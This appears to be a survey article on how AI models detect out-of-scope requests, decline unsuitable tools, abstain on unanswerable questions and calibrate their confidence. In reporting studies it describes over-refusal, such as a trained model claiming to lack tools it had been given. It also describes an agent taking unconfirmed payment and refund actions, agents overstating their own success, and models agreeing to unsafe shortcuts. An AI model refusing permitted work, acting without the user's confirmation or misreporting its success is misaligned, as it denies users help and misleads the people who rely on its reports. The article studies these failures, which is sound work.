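A large language model might classify near cases more accurately than a distance measure, but running one on every request is slow and expensive. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses one only when a small classifier's uncertainty score is above a threshold. The system then sends the request to Llama 3.1 8B with descriptions of the three most likely intents, and the model either picks one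 or labels the request out of scope.

The language model was trained to recognize out-of-scope requests without any real examples of them. For each ordinary request, the training data included a second example that listed three wrong intents and had "out of scope" as its answer. On requests from the company's own booking system, with the language model judging every request, this training raised out-of-scope recall from 40% to 70% and in-scope accuracy from 77% to 86%. Changing the threshold alone would have raised one and lowered the other, so the training made the model better at distinguishing in-scope from out-of-scope requests. However, only about half of the requests it rejected were actually out of scope.

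The system did not need to send every request to the language model. On three public sets of real chatbot messages, its average F1 score was 0.72 when it sent few requests and 0.76 when it sent either many or all of them.

On the same messages, Zaera and colleagues compared their system with an earlier method by Arora and colleagues, which uses a language model in two steps:

| Data set | In-scope accuracy, earlier method | In-scope accuracy, new system | Out-of-scope recall, earlier method | Out-of-scope recall, new system |
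|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 77% | 76% | 72% | 84% |
| Fitness supplements | 74% | 83% | 78% | 74% |
| Online gaming | 41% | 56% | 95% | 75% |

On the gaming messages, the earlier method has the higher F1 score because about 68% of the test messages are out of scope, which favors a method that rejects messages readily. If the rates in the table stayed the same, the new method would give more correct answers overall whenever fewer than about 42% of messages were out of scope. A company therefore needs to know what share of its own messages is out of scope before it can choose between the two.

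Sending uncertain requests to a larger language model can also make out-of-scope detection worse. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) trained five copies of BERT, a small language model, and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. On dialogue from television shows with 30 possible intents, BERT alone got only 11% of in-scope lines right but had an out-of-scope F1 of 49%. When a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 handled the uncertain lines, in-scope accuracy rose to 41%, but out-of-scope F1 fell to 28%. The uncertain lines included many of the out-of-scope ones, and the larger model assigned intents to them.

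A shorter list of options may help models recognize when none applies. In conversations with a hospital's receptionist robot, which had eight intents, Castillo-López and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 only the intents that BERT rated as likely. Out-of-scope F1 rose from 33% to 45%, with in-scope accuracy almost unchanged at about 92%. They suggest that language models are worse at rejecting a request when the list of intents is long. But on the television dialogue, shortening the list raised out-of-scope F1 by only one point.

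### Tools that cannot do the job

An agent chooses among tools, such as a weather service or a calendar, and uses one by writing a call with the necessary details. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test of this skill, includes an irrelevance test in which none of the available tools is suitable and the model should call none of them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 80.2% for leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 62.5% for open models.

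The irrelevance score needs to be read alongside the scores on tasks that require a call. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found that Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 100% on irrelevance and zero on every category that required a call. The official checker could not read the format of the model's calls and counted every answer without a readable call as a correct refusal. When the researchers accepted other formats, the model's irrelevance score fell to 87.5%.

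A model that rightly calls no tool can still respond badly. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes four responses: calling a tool, asking for missing details, saying that it cannot help, and answering directly. A direct answer is always wrong in this test because every question needs live data, a database or some other tool. When no tool fits, the tools offered are also closer to what the user needs than in BFCL. In one case, the user asks for a student's grades, but the only tool retrieves other student records.

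GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 64%, while the open models scored between 43% and 51%. The order of the two GPT models reversed on BFCL's irrelevance test, where GPT-4o scored 84% and GPT-4 Turbo 36%. Several open models often avoided an unsuitable tool call but then invented an answer or asked for more information instead of saying that they couldn't help. All these models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

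### Requests that happen to fit a tool's parameters

Suppose a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only tool checks prices for the Nintendo Switch. The tool can't answer the question, but the request supplies both inputs it requires, a game title and a region. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 5,050 such mismatches. Earlier tests usually paired requests with tools at random.

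With random tools, no model made a call in more than 0.16% of cases. With tools whose parameters fit the request, the models made a call in 11% to 42% of cases. The rate rose as the researchers added parameters that the request could fill, reaching 90% for one model with four extra parameters.

Topic could also explain the larger number, since a tool for Switch games is closer to the request than a random tool is. Liu and colleagues therefore kept the tool's purpose the same and replaced one of its parameters with one that the request did not supply. Wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for a model called Watt-Tool. When they moved details from the parameters into the tool's description, the tool's wording became more similar to the request's, but wrong calls became less frequent. The fit of the parameters thus has its own effect on wrong calls, although many remained after the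 researchers removed that fit.

On a subset of the mismatches, thinking mode reduced wrong calls from 47% to 31% for Qwen3-8B and from 51% to 29% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-32B made more wrong calls than the smaller versions. The study did not include any frontier models.

Adding a sentence that told the models to point out when no tool was suitable lowered the rate of unsuitable calls by 11 points on average. Showing Qwen3-8B a full example of a correct refusal raised its rate from 30% to 64%, perhaps because the example contained another tool whose parameters fit. The most effective remedy without retraining was to adjust the model's *attention*, the mechanism that controls how much each part of a text influences the others. The adjustment strengthened connections involved in comparing the tool's purpose with the request and weakened those involved in matching parameters. It reduced Qwen3-8B's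 rate from 30% to 4%. On a separate test of necessary calls, the model's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% when one call was needed and rose from 62% to 66% when several were.

### Training on near misses

Teaching a model to refuse unsuitable tools can easily teach it to refuse suitable ones. Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B on different mixtures of examples, most of them from public collections of tool use. They measured its refusals and necessary calls on BFCL. In a simulated online shop, they also counted the times it paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation:

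| Training | Unsuitable tools refused | Necessary calls correct | Unconfirmed actions in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88.8% | 88.0% | 7 |
| Unfiltered public examples | 95.8% | 31.4% | 37 |
| Examples without stock refusals | 75.0% | 84.8% | 24 |
| Same, plus tasks with the needed tool removed | 75.0% | 87.0% | 42 |
| Same as the third row, plus near misses | 89.6% | 86.7% | 64 |

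Training on the unfiltered examples, which contained stock phrases about lacking access to a tool, made the model severely over-restrictive. It had the best refusal results in the table, but it failed to make a call on 374 of 400 simple requests that each came with one suitable tool. In 255 of these cases, it said it lacked access to the tool it had just received.

Removing the stock phrases restored the necessary tool calls, but the model now tended to call whichever tool was closest in topic, even when it was unsuitable. For example, it used a mortgage calculator for a question about compound interest, and a tool for internal rates of return when the user wanted an external one. Its training had included no examples of tools that looked suitable but weren't.

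Adding tasks with the necessary tool removed did not help on this test. A model can learn to refuse when no tool resembles the request but still call a tool that resembles it and doesn't fit. The near-miss examples covered this second case. To make them, the researchers took requests that originally led to a call and replaced the tools with others on a similar topic. They kept only cases in which the original model declined to make a call, and used its answers as the training targets. With 1,500 of these examples, the refusal rate rose from 75.0% to 89.6%.

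This is about the same as the original model's 88.8%. Because the original model chose the cases and wrote the answers, the training mainly restored a judgement that earlier training had damaged. On requests contributed by BFCL's users, the refusal rate rose by only 3 points and stayed below the original model's. The experiment used one small model and one training run.

The main drawback of near-miss training was a rise in unconfirmed actions. The share of refunds for delivered orders that the shop assistant handled correctly fell from 86% to 5%, because it issued them without asking the user to confirm. Kovalenko and Redchych think that learning to choose more sharply between calling a tool and declining weakened the intermediate step of asking for confirmation.

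Preference training may teach a model to avoid irrelevant calls with less loss of accuracy on necessary ones. It shows the model a good and a bad response to the same request and rewards it for favouring the good one. When Ross and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correct responses alone, its score on BFCL's irrelevance test rose from 41% to 68%, but its accuracy on necessary calls fell from 58% to 52%. With preference training, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 36% to 78% on irrelevance and kept its accuracy on necessary calls at about 62%, though the smaller model still lost 4 points on necessary calls.

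### Questions with something missing

A question can also be impossible to answer as it stands. If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out a dog's dose without knowing its weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 data sets of such questions with answerable ones and tested 20 models. The unanswerable questions fall into six groups: missing facts, unclear intentions, false premises, matters of opinion, unknown answers, and events too recent for the model's training data.

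For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A problem about a baker who makes 96 rolls and sells 70 would become "How many rolls are left?" A model counts as abstaining if it says it does not know, points out what is missing, or answers only in part. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

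The results varied widely by data set. Models almost always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on medical questions that lacked necessary details. Llama models ranging from 8 to 405 billion parameters performed about equally well on average.

Training for extended reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The researchers compared two reasoning models, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics and science, where they often made up facts missing from the question. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

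Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the rewards are the cause, because training on problems with a known answer never rewards a model for saying that there isn't one. A separate comparison supports this, since another model became worse at abstaining after the training stage that rewarded correct answers to such problems. But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and varying how long OpenAI's o1 reasoned gave mixed results. The figure also doesn't show that thinking mode harms abstention in the models of late 2026, whose developers may reward abstention differently. The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so a wrong answer does not always mean that the model failed to notice the problem with the question.

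A system prompt that described when to abstain improved the results for both kinds of model, without many more unnecessary abstentions.

### Adjusting how readily a model abstains

Developers can also build a threshold for answering into the rewards. Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer, none for a wrong one and c points for abstaining. If its chance of being right is p, answering is worth p points on average, so it should answer only when p is greater than c. With c = 0.2, it should attempt a question it has a 30% chance of getting right, and with c = 0.8, it should abstain even when that chance is 70%.

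*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) makes this value adjustable after training. A sentence in the prompt describes the level of risk, which corresponds to an abstention reward between 0.2 and 0.8. The same model could then be more cautious in a medical service than in a quiz game. The paper tests the method on 8,220 questions from AbstentionBench, of which 45% are unanswerable. The method relies on the model being well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its chance of being right.

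Abstaining is more useful when the model also explains what is wrong with the question. Asking "How much does the dog weigh?" helps the dog's owner by identifying the missing information, which "I can't answer that" fails to do. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to abstain and to give this kind of clarification. Its test, Abstain-Test, measures refusals of unanswerable questions, accuracy on answerable ones, and the quality of the clarifications. Older tests have no reference explanations, so they can measure only refusals and accuracy.

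The paper also removes the option "I don't know" from an older multiple-choice test. That option gave every question a correct choice, which a model could find by elimination. Without it, the model has to reject the whole list unprompted, which is closer to ordinary use.

### How newer models compare

The best-known proprietary models in AbstentionBench, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024. More recent models do much better at one of the benchmark's older tasks, SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), a study from November, a Claude model answered only 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and a Gemini model only 11.3%. Three open models answered between 29% and 51%.

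Gemini answered 138 more unanswerable questions than Claude, but it also matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable ones. The two models wrongly abstained about equally often, so most of the second difference came from the wording or content of their answers rather than from greater willingness to answer. Further training on the task reduced both kinds of error in the open models, as it had for Zaera and colleagues.

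Some models are too cautious even when they have the information they need. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) gives models documents and measures how often they decline to answer a question that the documents do answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of the time, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude correctly abstained every time the documents contradicted one another, while many of the other models relied on a single document and missed the conflict.

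*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) most directly tests whether models can reject every option. It gives eight current models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science and lets them abstain. It then replaces the correct option with a wrong one, so that abstaining is the only right response. With the correct option present, the abstention rate ranged from zero for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Gemini models at about 6% and the Claude models between 36% and 49%. Removing the correct option raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points).

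Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions without a correct option, far more often than Terra, but mostly because it abstains readily in general. It also abstained on 63% of the questions that had a correct option, so its sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it distinguished the two kinds of question, was only about 0.3. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a d′ of about 1.1 when judging physics formulas, even though it objected much less often.

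The Arctic questions also test knowledge. A model that cannot answer a question has good reason to abstain even when the correct option is listed, and it cannot detect when that option has been removed. Researchers could control for this by first asking each question without options and then analysing only those the model answered correctly.

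## Confidence on either side of a limit

A model can answer a question, abstain, or answer and give the probability that its answer is right. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

A model's confidence in its answer is distinct from its judgement of whether a rule is valid. A model that recognizes a rule's limit and switches to the correct replacement has no reason to become less confident. Calibration requires only that confidence fall where accuracy falls.

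### How researchers obtain confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the model's confidence in option C. This measure works badly when the model reasons in writing first, as Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Once the reasoning includes the words "the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very likely as a continuation of that text.

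Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but the result depends on how they ask. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence varied too much between question formats to be a stable property of a model. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. On a hard ten-option test in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models stated confidence 25 to 60 points above their own token probabilities and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy.

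Agreement among repeated answers is a third source of confidence estimates. If a model gives the same answer in eight of ten attempts, its confidence in that answer is 80%. This measure is particularly weak at a rule's limit, because a model that overextends the rule in the same way every time gets a confidence of 100% in a wrong answer.

### Three measures

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

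ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 15 points in the first bin and matches it in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. ECE does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers also report *overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

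The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Unlike expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score also improves when a model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

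A *risk-coverage curve* shows how often a model would be wrong if it answered only the questions it was most confident about. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. If 2% of the most confident half of a model's answers are wrong, and 20% of all its answers are wrong, the curve rises from 2% risk at half coverage to 20% at full coverage. If confidence is unrelated to whether answers are right, the curve is flat.

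### How a pooled score hides failure

Suppose a model answers 900 inside problems and 100 outside problems, always with 90% confidence:

| Problems | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 inside | 864 | 96% | 90% | −6 points |
| 100 outside | 36 | 36% | 90% | 54 points |
| All 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0 |

All the answers fall into one bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the pooled ECE is zero. Yet the model is slightly underconfident inside the limit and 54 points overconfident outside it. The pooled ECE also depends on the mix of problems. If half of a user's problems were inside the limit and half outside, accuracy would be 66% and the model would be 24 points overconfident.

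The other measures are less misleading. The risk-coverage curve is flat at 10%, because constant confidence cannot be used to rank the answers. The Brier score is 0.090, compared with 0.058 for a model that gives the same answers with 96% confidence inside the limit and 36% outside. But 0.090 looks respectable by itself, and locating the problem requires separate scores, which are 0.042 inside and 0.522 outside.

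Real models show the same kind of cancellation between easy and hard problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined a training method that rewards calibrated confidence. The trained model was underconfident on the MATH competition problems and overconfident on the harder AIME 2026 problems.

### Moving a problem across the limit in steps

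A better test changes one quantity in small steps until the problem crosses the rule's limit, and records accuracy and confidence at each step. The pot of water provides an example. It holds 1 kg of water at 20 °C, so the heating formula stops working once the stove has added 336 kJ. These invented results are for three models with the same accuracy:

| Heat added | Formula's answer | Correct answer | Accuracy | Confidence, model A | Confidence, model B | Confidence, model C |
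|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 294 kJ | 90 °C | 90 °C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 336 kJ | 100 °C | 100 °C | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 378 kJ | 110 °C | 100 °C | 40% | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| 420 kJ | 120 °C | 100 °C | 40% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| 462 kJ | 130 °C | 100 °C | 40% | 40% | 45% | 95% |

Model A's confidence falls where its accuracy does. Model B's confidence falls later than its accuracy, perhaps because the model reacts only once the formula gives an absurdly high temperature. Model C's confidence does not fall. A researcher can measure the delay as the distance between the points where accuracy and confidence have each dropped halfway. For model B, these points are at about 357 and 420 kJ, a delay of about 63 kJ.

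The test needs a control because confidence might fall just because the numbers get larger. Using 2 kg of water moves the limit from 336 kJ to 672 kJ. If confidence still falls near 336 kJ, the model is not responding to the limit. Like a test with matched pairs, this test needs many rules, with steps measured from each rule's own limit.

When a rule becomes inaccurate gradually, its limit depends on how much error the scoring allows. With a tolerance of 5%, the linear rule for carbon dioxide gives acceptable answers up to about 308 ppm and unacceptable ones above that. The question should therefore state the tolerance. Otherwise, a model might give its confidence that the answer is roughly right, while the researcher checks whether it is within 5%.

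### The nearest experiments

No published study appears to have run this test across the limit of a rule. Michael and colleagues come close by changing the difficulty of a question in steps. Their test, LifeEval, gives a person's sex and minimum age and asks a model to guess the person's age at death. The model also states its confidence that the guess is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the actual probability.

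Confidence was higher for the larger margin, but it rose less than the actual probability did. Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, confidence averaged 34.2% for the one-year margin, where the actual probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the actual probability was 92.0%. Psychologists described this pattern in people in 1977 and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise whenever confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, even if a model isn't biased towards high numbers.

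Models marketed for reasoning did much better than the others. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means confidence fully tracks difficulty and 1 means it does not respond at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73, with Claude Haiku 3 at almost exactly 1. But LifeEval's questions state the margin, which signals that the task has become harder, while a problem beyond a rule's limit usually contains no such signal.

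A second experiment concerns the boundary between two answers, not the limit of a rule. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) changed images in small steps from clearly favouring one answer to clearly favouring the other. In one task, the model compared the contrast of two patches. They measured confidence as the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers. This difference shrank to zero where the model switched answers and grew again on the other side.

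In a task about size, Qwen 2.5 7B was biased against one answer, so it switched answers at the wrong point. Its confidence was therefore lowest at that point rather than at the true boundary. If rules work similarly, a model that misplaces a rule's limit could be confident on both sides of the true limit and have low confidence only where its own answers change.

However, the analogy has a weakness. When Qwen made a mistake on an image that strongly favoured the other answer, its confidence tended to be low, because nuisance details had pushed it barely over its decision boundary. A model that overextends the formula applies it at 462 kJ exactly as it did at 294 kJ, so there is no similar reason to expect low confidence.

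Paired problems offer a third comparison. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Some of the originals had missing conditions or contradictions. Every model was more confident after the repair, but only by about 2 to 11 points, so the models reacted only weakly to the faults.

### Calibration on unfamiliar data

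Several studies measure calibration before and after a larger change in the data. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested small models that choose from a list of options, as an automated system does when it sorts customer messages. The reference tasks cover news topics, film reviews, reading comprehension and school science. These are some of the results before any further training:

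| Task | Qwen3-0.6B accuracy | Qwen3-0.6B ECE | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tasks | 73% | 0.18 | 91% | 0.08 |
| General knowledge, 4 options | 43% | 0.35 | 71% | 0.26 |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 28% | 0.58 | 60% | 0.38 |
| Bank messages, 77 options | 18% | 0.47 | 55% | 0.40 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. But the new tasks are also harder, and two of them have far more options, so the results do not isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Changing only how common each news topic was did not lower accuracy.

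Training on the reference tasks helped, as did *temperature scaling*, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number chosen using problems with known answers. Together they lowered the average ECE on nine changed data sets from 0.29 to 0.09 for the smaller model and from 0.18 to 0.08 for the larger one. On the three new tasks in the table, ECE was still between 0.08 and 0.17, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on the reference tasks.

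Agreement among repeated answers may stay better calibrated than token probabilities when conditions change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted an agreement-based method to mathematics problems in one group of languages and tested it on another, such as Romance and non-Romance languages. Its calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But translating a problem does not change the correct method for solving it, so this result may not hold beyond a rule's limit, where repeated answers can all use the same wrong method.

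### Why a threshold tuned inside may fail outside

Developers often let a system answer only when its confidence is above a threshold. They choose the threshold on problems with known answers so that the error rate stays below a target. Any statistical guarantee depends on later problems coming from the same population as the ones used to choose the threshold.

In the pooled example, every answer passes a threshold of 80%. The error rate is 4% inside the limit and 64% outside it. Developers who tuned the threshold only on problems inside the limit would see only the 4% error rate, which looks safe.

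Saeed and colleagues set thresholds with a target error rate of 10% and tested them on nine changed data sets, using three trained copies of each model. When the confidence score was the highest probability of any option, the smaller model's error rate exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests. With a score that also considered the number of options and the gap between the top two, it exceeded the target in 5 tests, but the model answered only 38% of the questions. The larger model's error rate exceeded the target in 5 tests with the first score and 3 with the second.

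A system can also keep its error rate low by refusing to answer. When the target error rate was 5%, the researchers' full system never exceeded it with the smaller model, because it answered none of the questions from the changed data sets.

If a model is too confident but its right answers still rank above its wrong ones in confidence, a stricter threshold for accepting answers works. No threshold works once that ranking has broken down. On the bank messages and financial tweets, even the 5% of answers in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

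Recalibration fitted inside a limit may also fail outside it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence, which fell to at most 0.032 after the researchers fitted a correction to questions with known answers. Stated confidence can therefore contain useful information even when the numbers are wrong. But a correction fitted inside a limit would turn "90%" into the same number on both sides, even though the model's accuracy at that stated confidence might be 96% on one side and 36% on the other.

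Thresholds sometimes transfer from one test to another. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set them on LongFact, a test of factual accuracy in long answers, and applied them to a similar test, FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, though the trade-off between errors and coverage was worse. Both tests involve the same kind of work, so moving between them is a milder change than crossing a rule's limit.

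### Predicting success before and after an attempt

A model can also estimate its chance of success before it starts a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for such estimates on 1,140 programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for those they could not.

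The researchers then offered the models nine programming contracts in a row. Each paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and about half were within the model's ability. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. Claude did not get better at telling which contracts it could complete, so in signal detection theory its improvement counts as a change in criterion rather than sensitivity.

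Like pooled calibration, an accurate overall prediction can hide poor judgement of individual problems. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether to attempt a mathematics problem or pass it to a stronger model. After training on explanations from a stronger model, it chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, a lower share than if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning raised the share of right decisions to 87.8%.

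*Blind Spots* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own success on two sets of computer tasks, one harder than the other. Every model lowered its prediction for the harder set, but by less than its success rate fell. Overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. This matches the result from LifeEval, but with only two levels of difficulty.

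Finishing a task does not necessarily correct the estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models judged completed attempts at 100 difficult programming tasks:

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on simpler questions, confidence was usually somewhat better calibrated after the model had answered than before. This was especially true in mathematics, where working through a calculation can reveal difficulties that weren't apparent from the question.

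More reasoning can also make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised o3-mini's ECE by 7 points and a Claude model's by 2. Accuracy on these questions is zero by construction, so the increase comes entirely from higher confidence. This does not show that reasoning harms calibration overall, and in LifeEval the reasoning models were better calibrated.

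### Counting until the count is lost

Confidence should also fall at the limit of a model's own competence. Counting is a clear case because, like column addition, it works at any length. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants, without access to tools, how many times a letter appeared in a sequence such as "a, a, a, a".

Each model counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. Beyond that length, its answers were often round numbers far from the correct count, most commonly 500. Dai and Fan conclude that the models use a limited number of internal states, like counting on fingers, and guess once these run out.

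A later version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), covers 205 models and defines the limit as the length up to which a model is usually exactly right. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Across 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. The limit also depended on the symbols used. Claude Sonnet 5 could count to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§).

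The later version also shows that not every wrong answer is a guess. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low, so it had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count. When the researchers asked only for the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 cases, at lengths up to 479.

These errors make it harder to tell from wrong answers whether a model is overextending a rule or lacks the competence to do the task. Wrong counts cluster around 500 or around the true count minus 100, although no old rule produces those values. Clustering is therefore evidence of overextension only if the answers match a value the researcher calculated from the old rule in advance.

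Neither version measured the models' confidence in their answers. The models replied with a single number, which the researchers compared with the true count. The May version comes closest, by comparing the score that one open model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the correct number with the scores it gave competing numbers. The correct number led clearly at short lengths, but its lead shrank near the limit, and sometimes a competing number scored higher. This shows that the model stopped favouring the right answer, but it doesn't show that the model became unsure, because it could have answered "60" to a sequence of 40 letters with high confidence.

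The counting test would nevertheless suit the stepwise method well. Its difficulty increases one item at a time, accuracy drops within a narrow range, and the correct answer is always known. Researchers would only need to ask the model for its confidence, as a percentage, with each count. A model whose confidence fell at the length where its accuracy drops could then switch to a tool, such as a short program that counts the letters.

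## Noticing a limit without acting on it

When DeepSeek V4 Flash judged physics formulas, it often rejected a formula and then used it anyway. A warning does little to prevent this kind of failure, because it repeats a judgement the model has already made. To find such failures, researchers need evidence, separate from the final answer, that the model recognized the limit. They can ask the model for a judgement, read its written reasoning, or train a *probe*, a simple classifier that looks for a signal in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

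### Looking for recognition apart from the answer

A model may point out a flaw in a question when asked to judge it but not when asked to answer it. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, tested four models on 1,000 faulty science questions they collected from students. In one example, a combined set of card decks contains 543 clubs, Jake is holding 561, and he puts 111 back. When asked how many clubs were then in the deck, GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93. When asked whether the question had a problem, it answered that Jake could not hold more clubs than there were.

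These are the shares of questions in which each model pointed out a fault:

| Model | Asked to answer | Asked to answer or state what prevents an answer | Asked whether the question has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |

The last column probably overstates what the models notice unprompted. Every question in the test is faulty, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The request also prompts the model to look for faults, which it may not have done while answering. An objection can also rest partly on a bad reason. GPT-4 added that a deck has only 13 clubs, which is irrelevant when the question combines several decks.

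Judgements can also fail to reveal recognition, because they depend on when the researcher asks for them. DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected formulas less than half as often when asked before solving a problem as when asked alongside the solution. In Zhang's invented physical worlds, models reviewing their own work found no error in 22 of 30 flawed attempts.

The text a model writes before its answer can show that it recognizes a limit, without an extra question. *CausalT5k* (2026) tests five models on claims with a flaw in their causal reasoning, such as a hidden third factor that explains a correlation. The models named a flaw in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases their final answer did not fit the flaw they had named. Llama 3.3 70B named the flaw in 91.2% of cases, but it both named the flaw and answered accordingly in only 41.7%.

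*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that a model may notice a problem without writing it down. A reader can also read too much into a passing remark, since a model that weighs several options will write objections to most of them.

The same paper examined 5,094 failures by 18 models in simulated teamwork, such as agreeing to an unsafe shortcut. In 45% of them, the model had recognized the problem first, and for frontier models the share was 62%. This share can be higher for a stronger model simply because it notices more problems, even if it is no worse at acting on them. Suppose two models each act correctly on 80% of the problems they notice. If one notices 50 problems out of 100, it fails on the 50 it missed and 10 it noticed, so 17% of its 60 failures come after noticing. If the other notices 95, it fails on the 5 it missed and 19 it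 noticed, so 79% of its 24 failures come after noticing.

A probe is a simple classifier that uses the model's activations rather than its words. Researchers record activations on cases with known labels, fit the classifier to some of them and test it on the rest. The probe can miss a signal that is too complex for a simple classifier. It can also detect a signal unrelated to recognition, for instance if the faulty questions are shorter because someone deleted a sentence from each.

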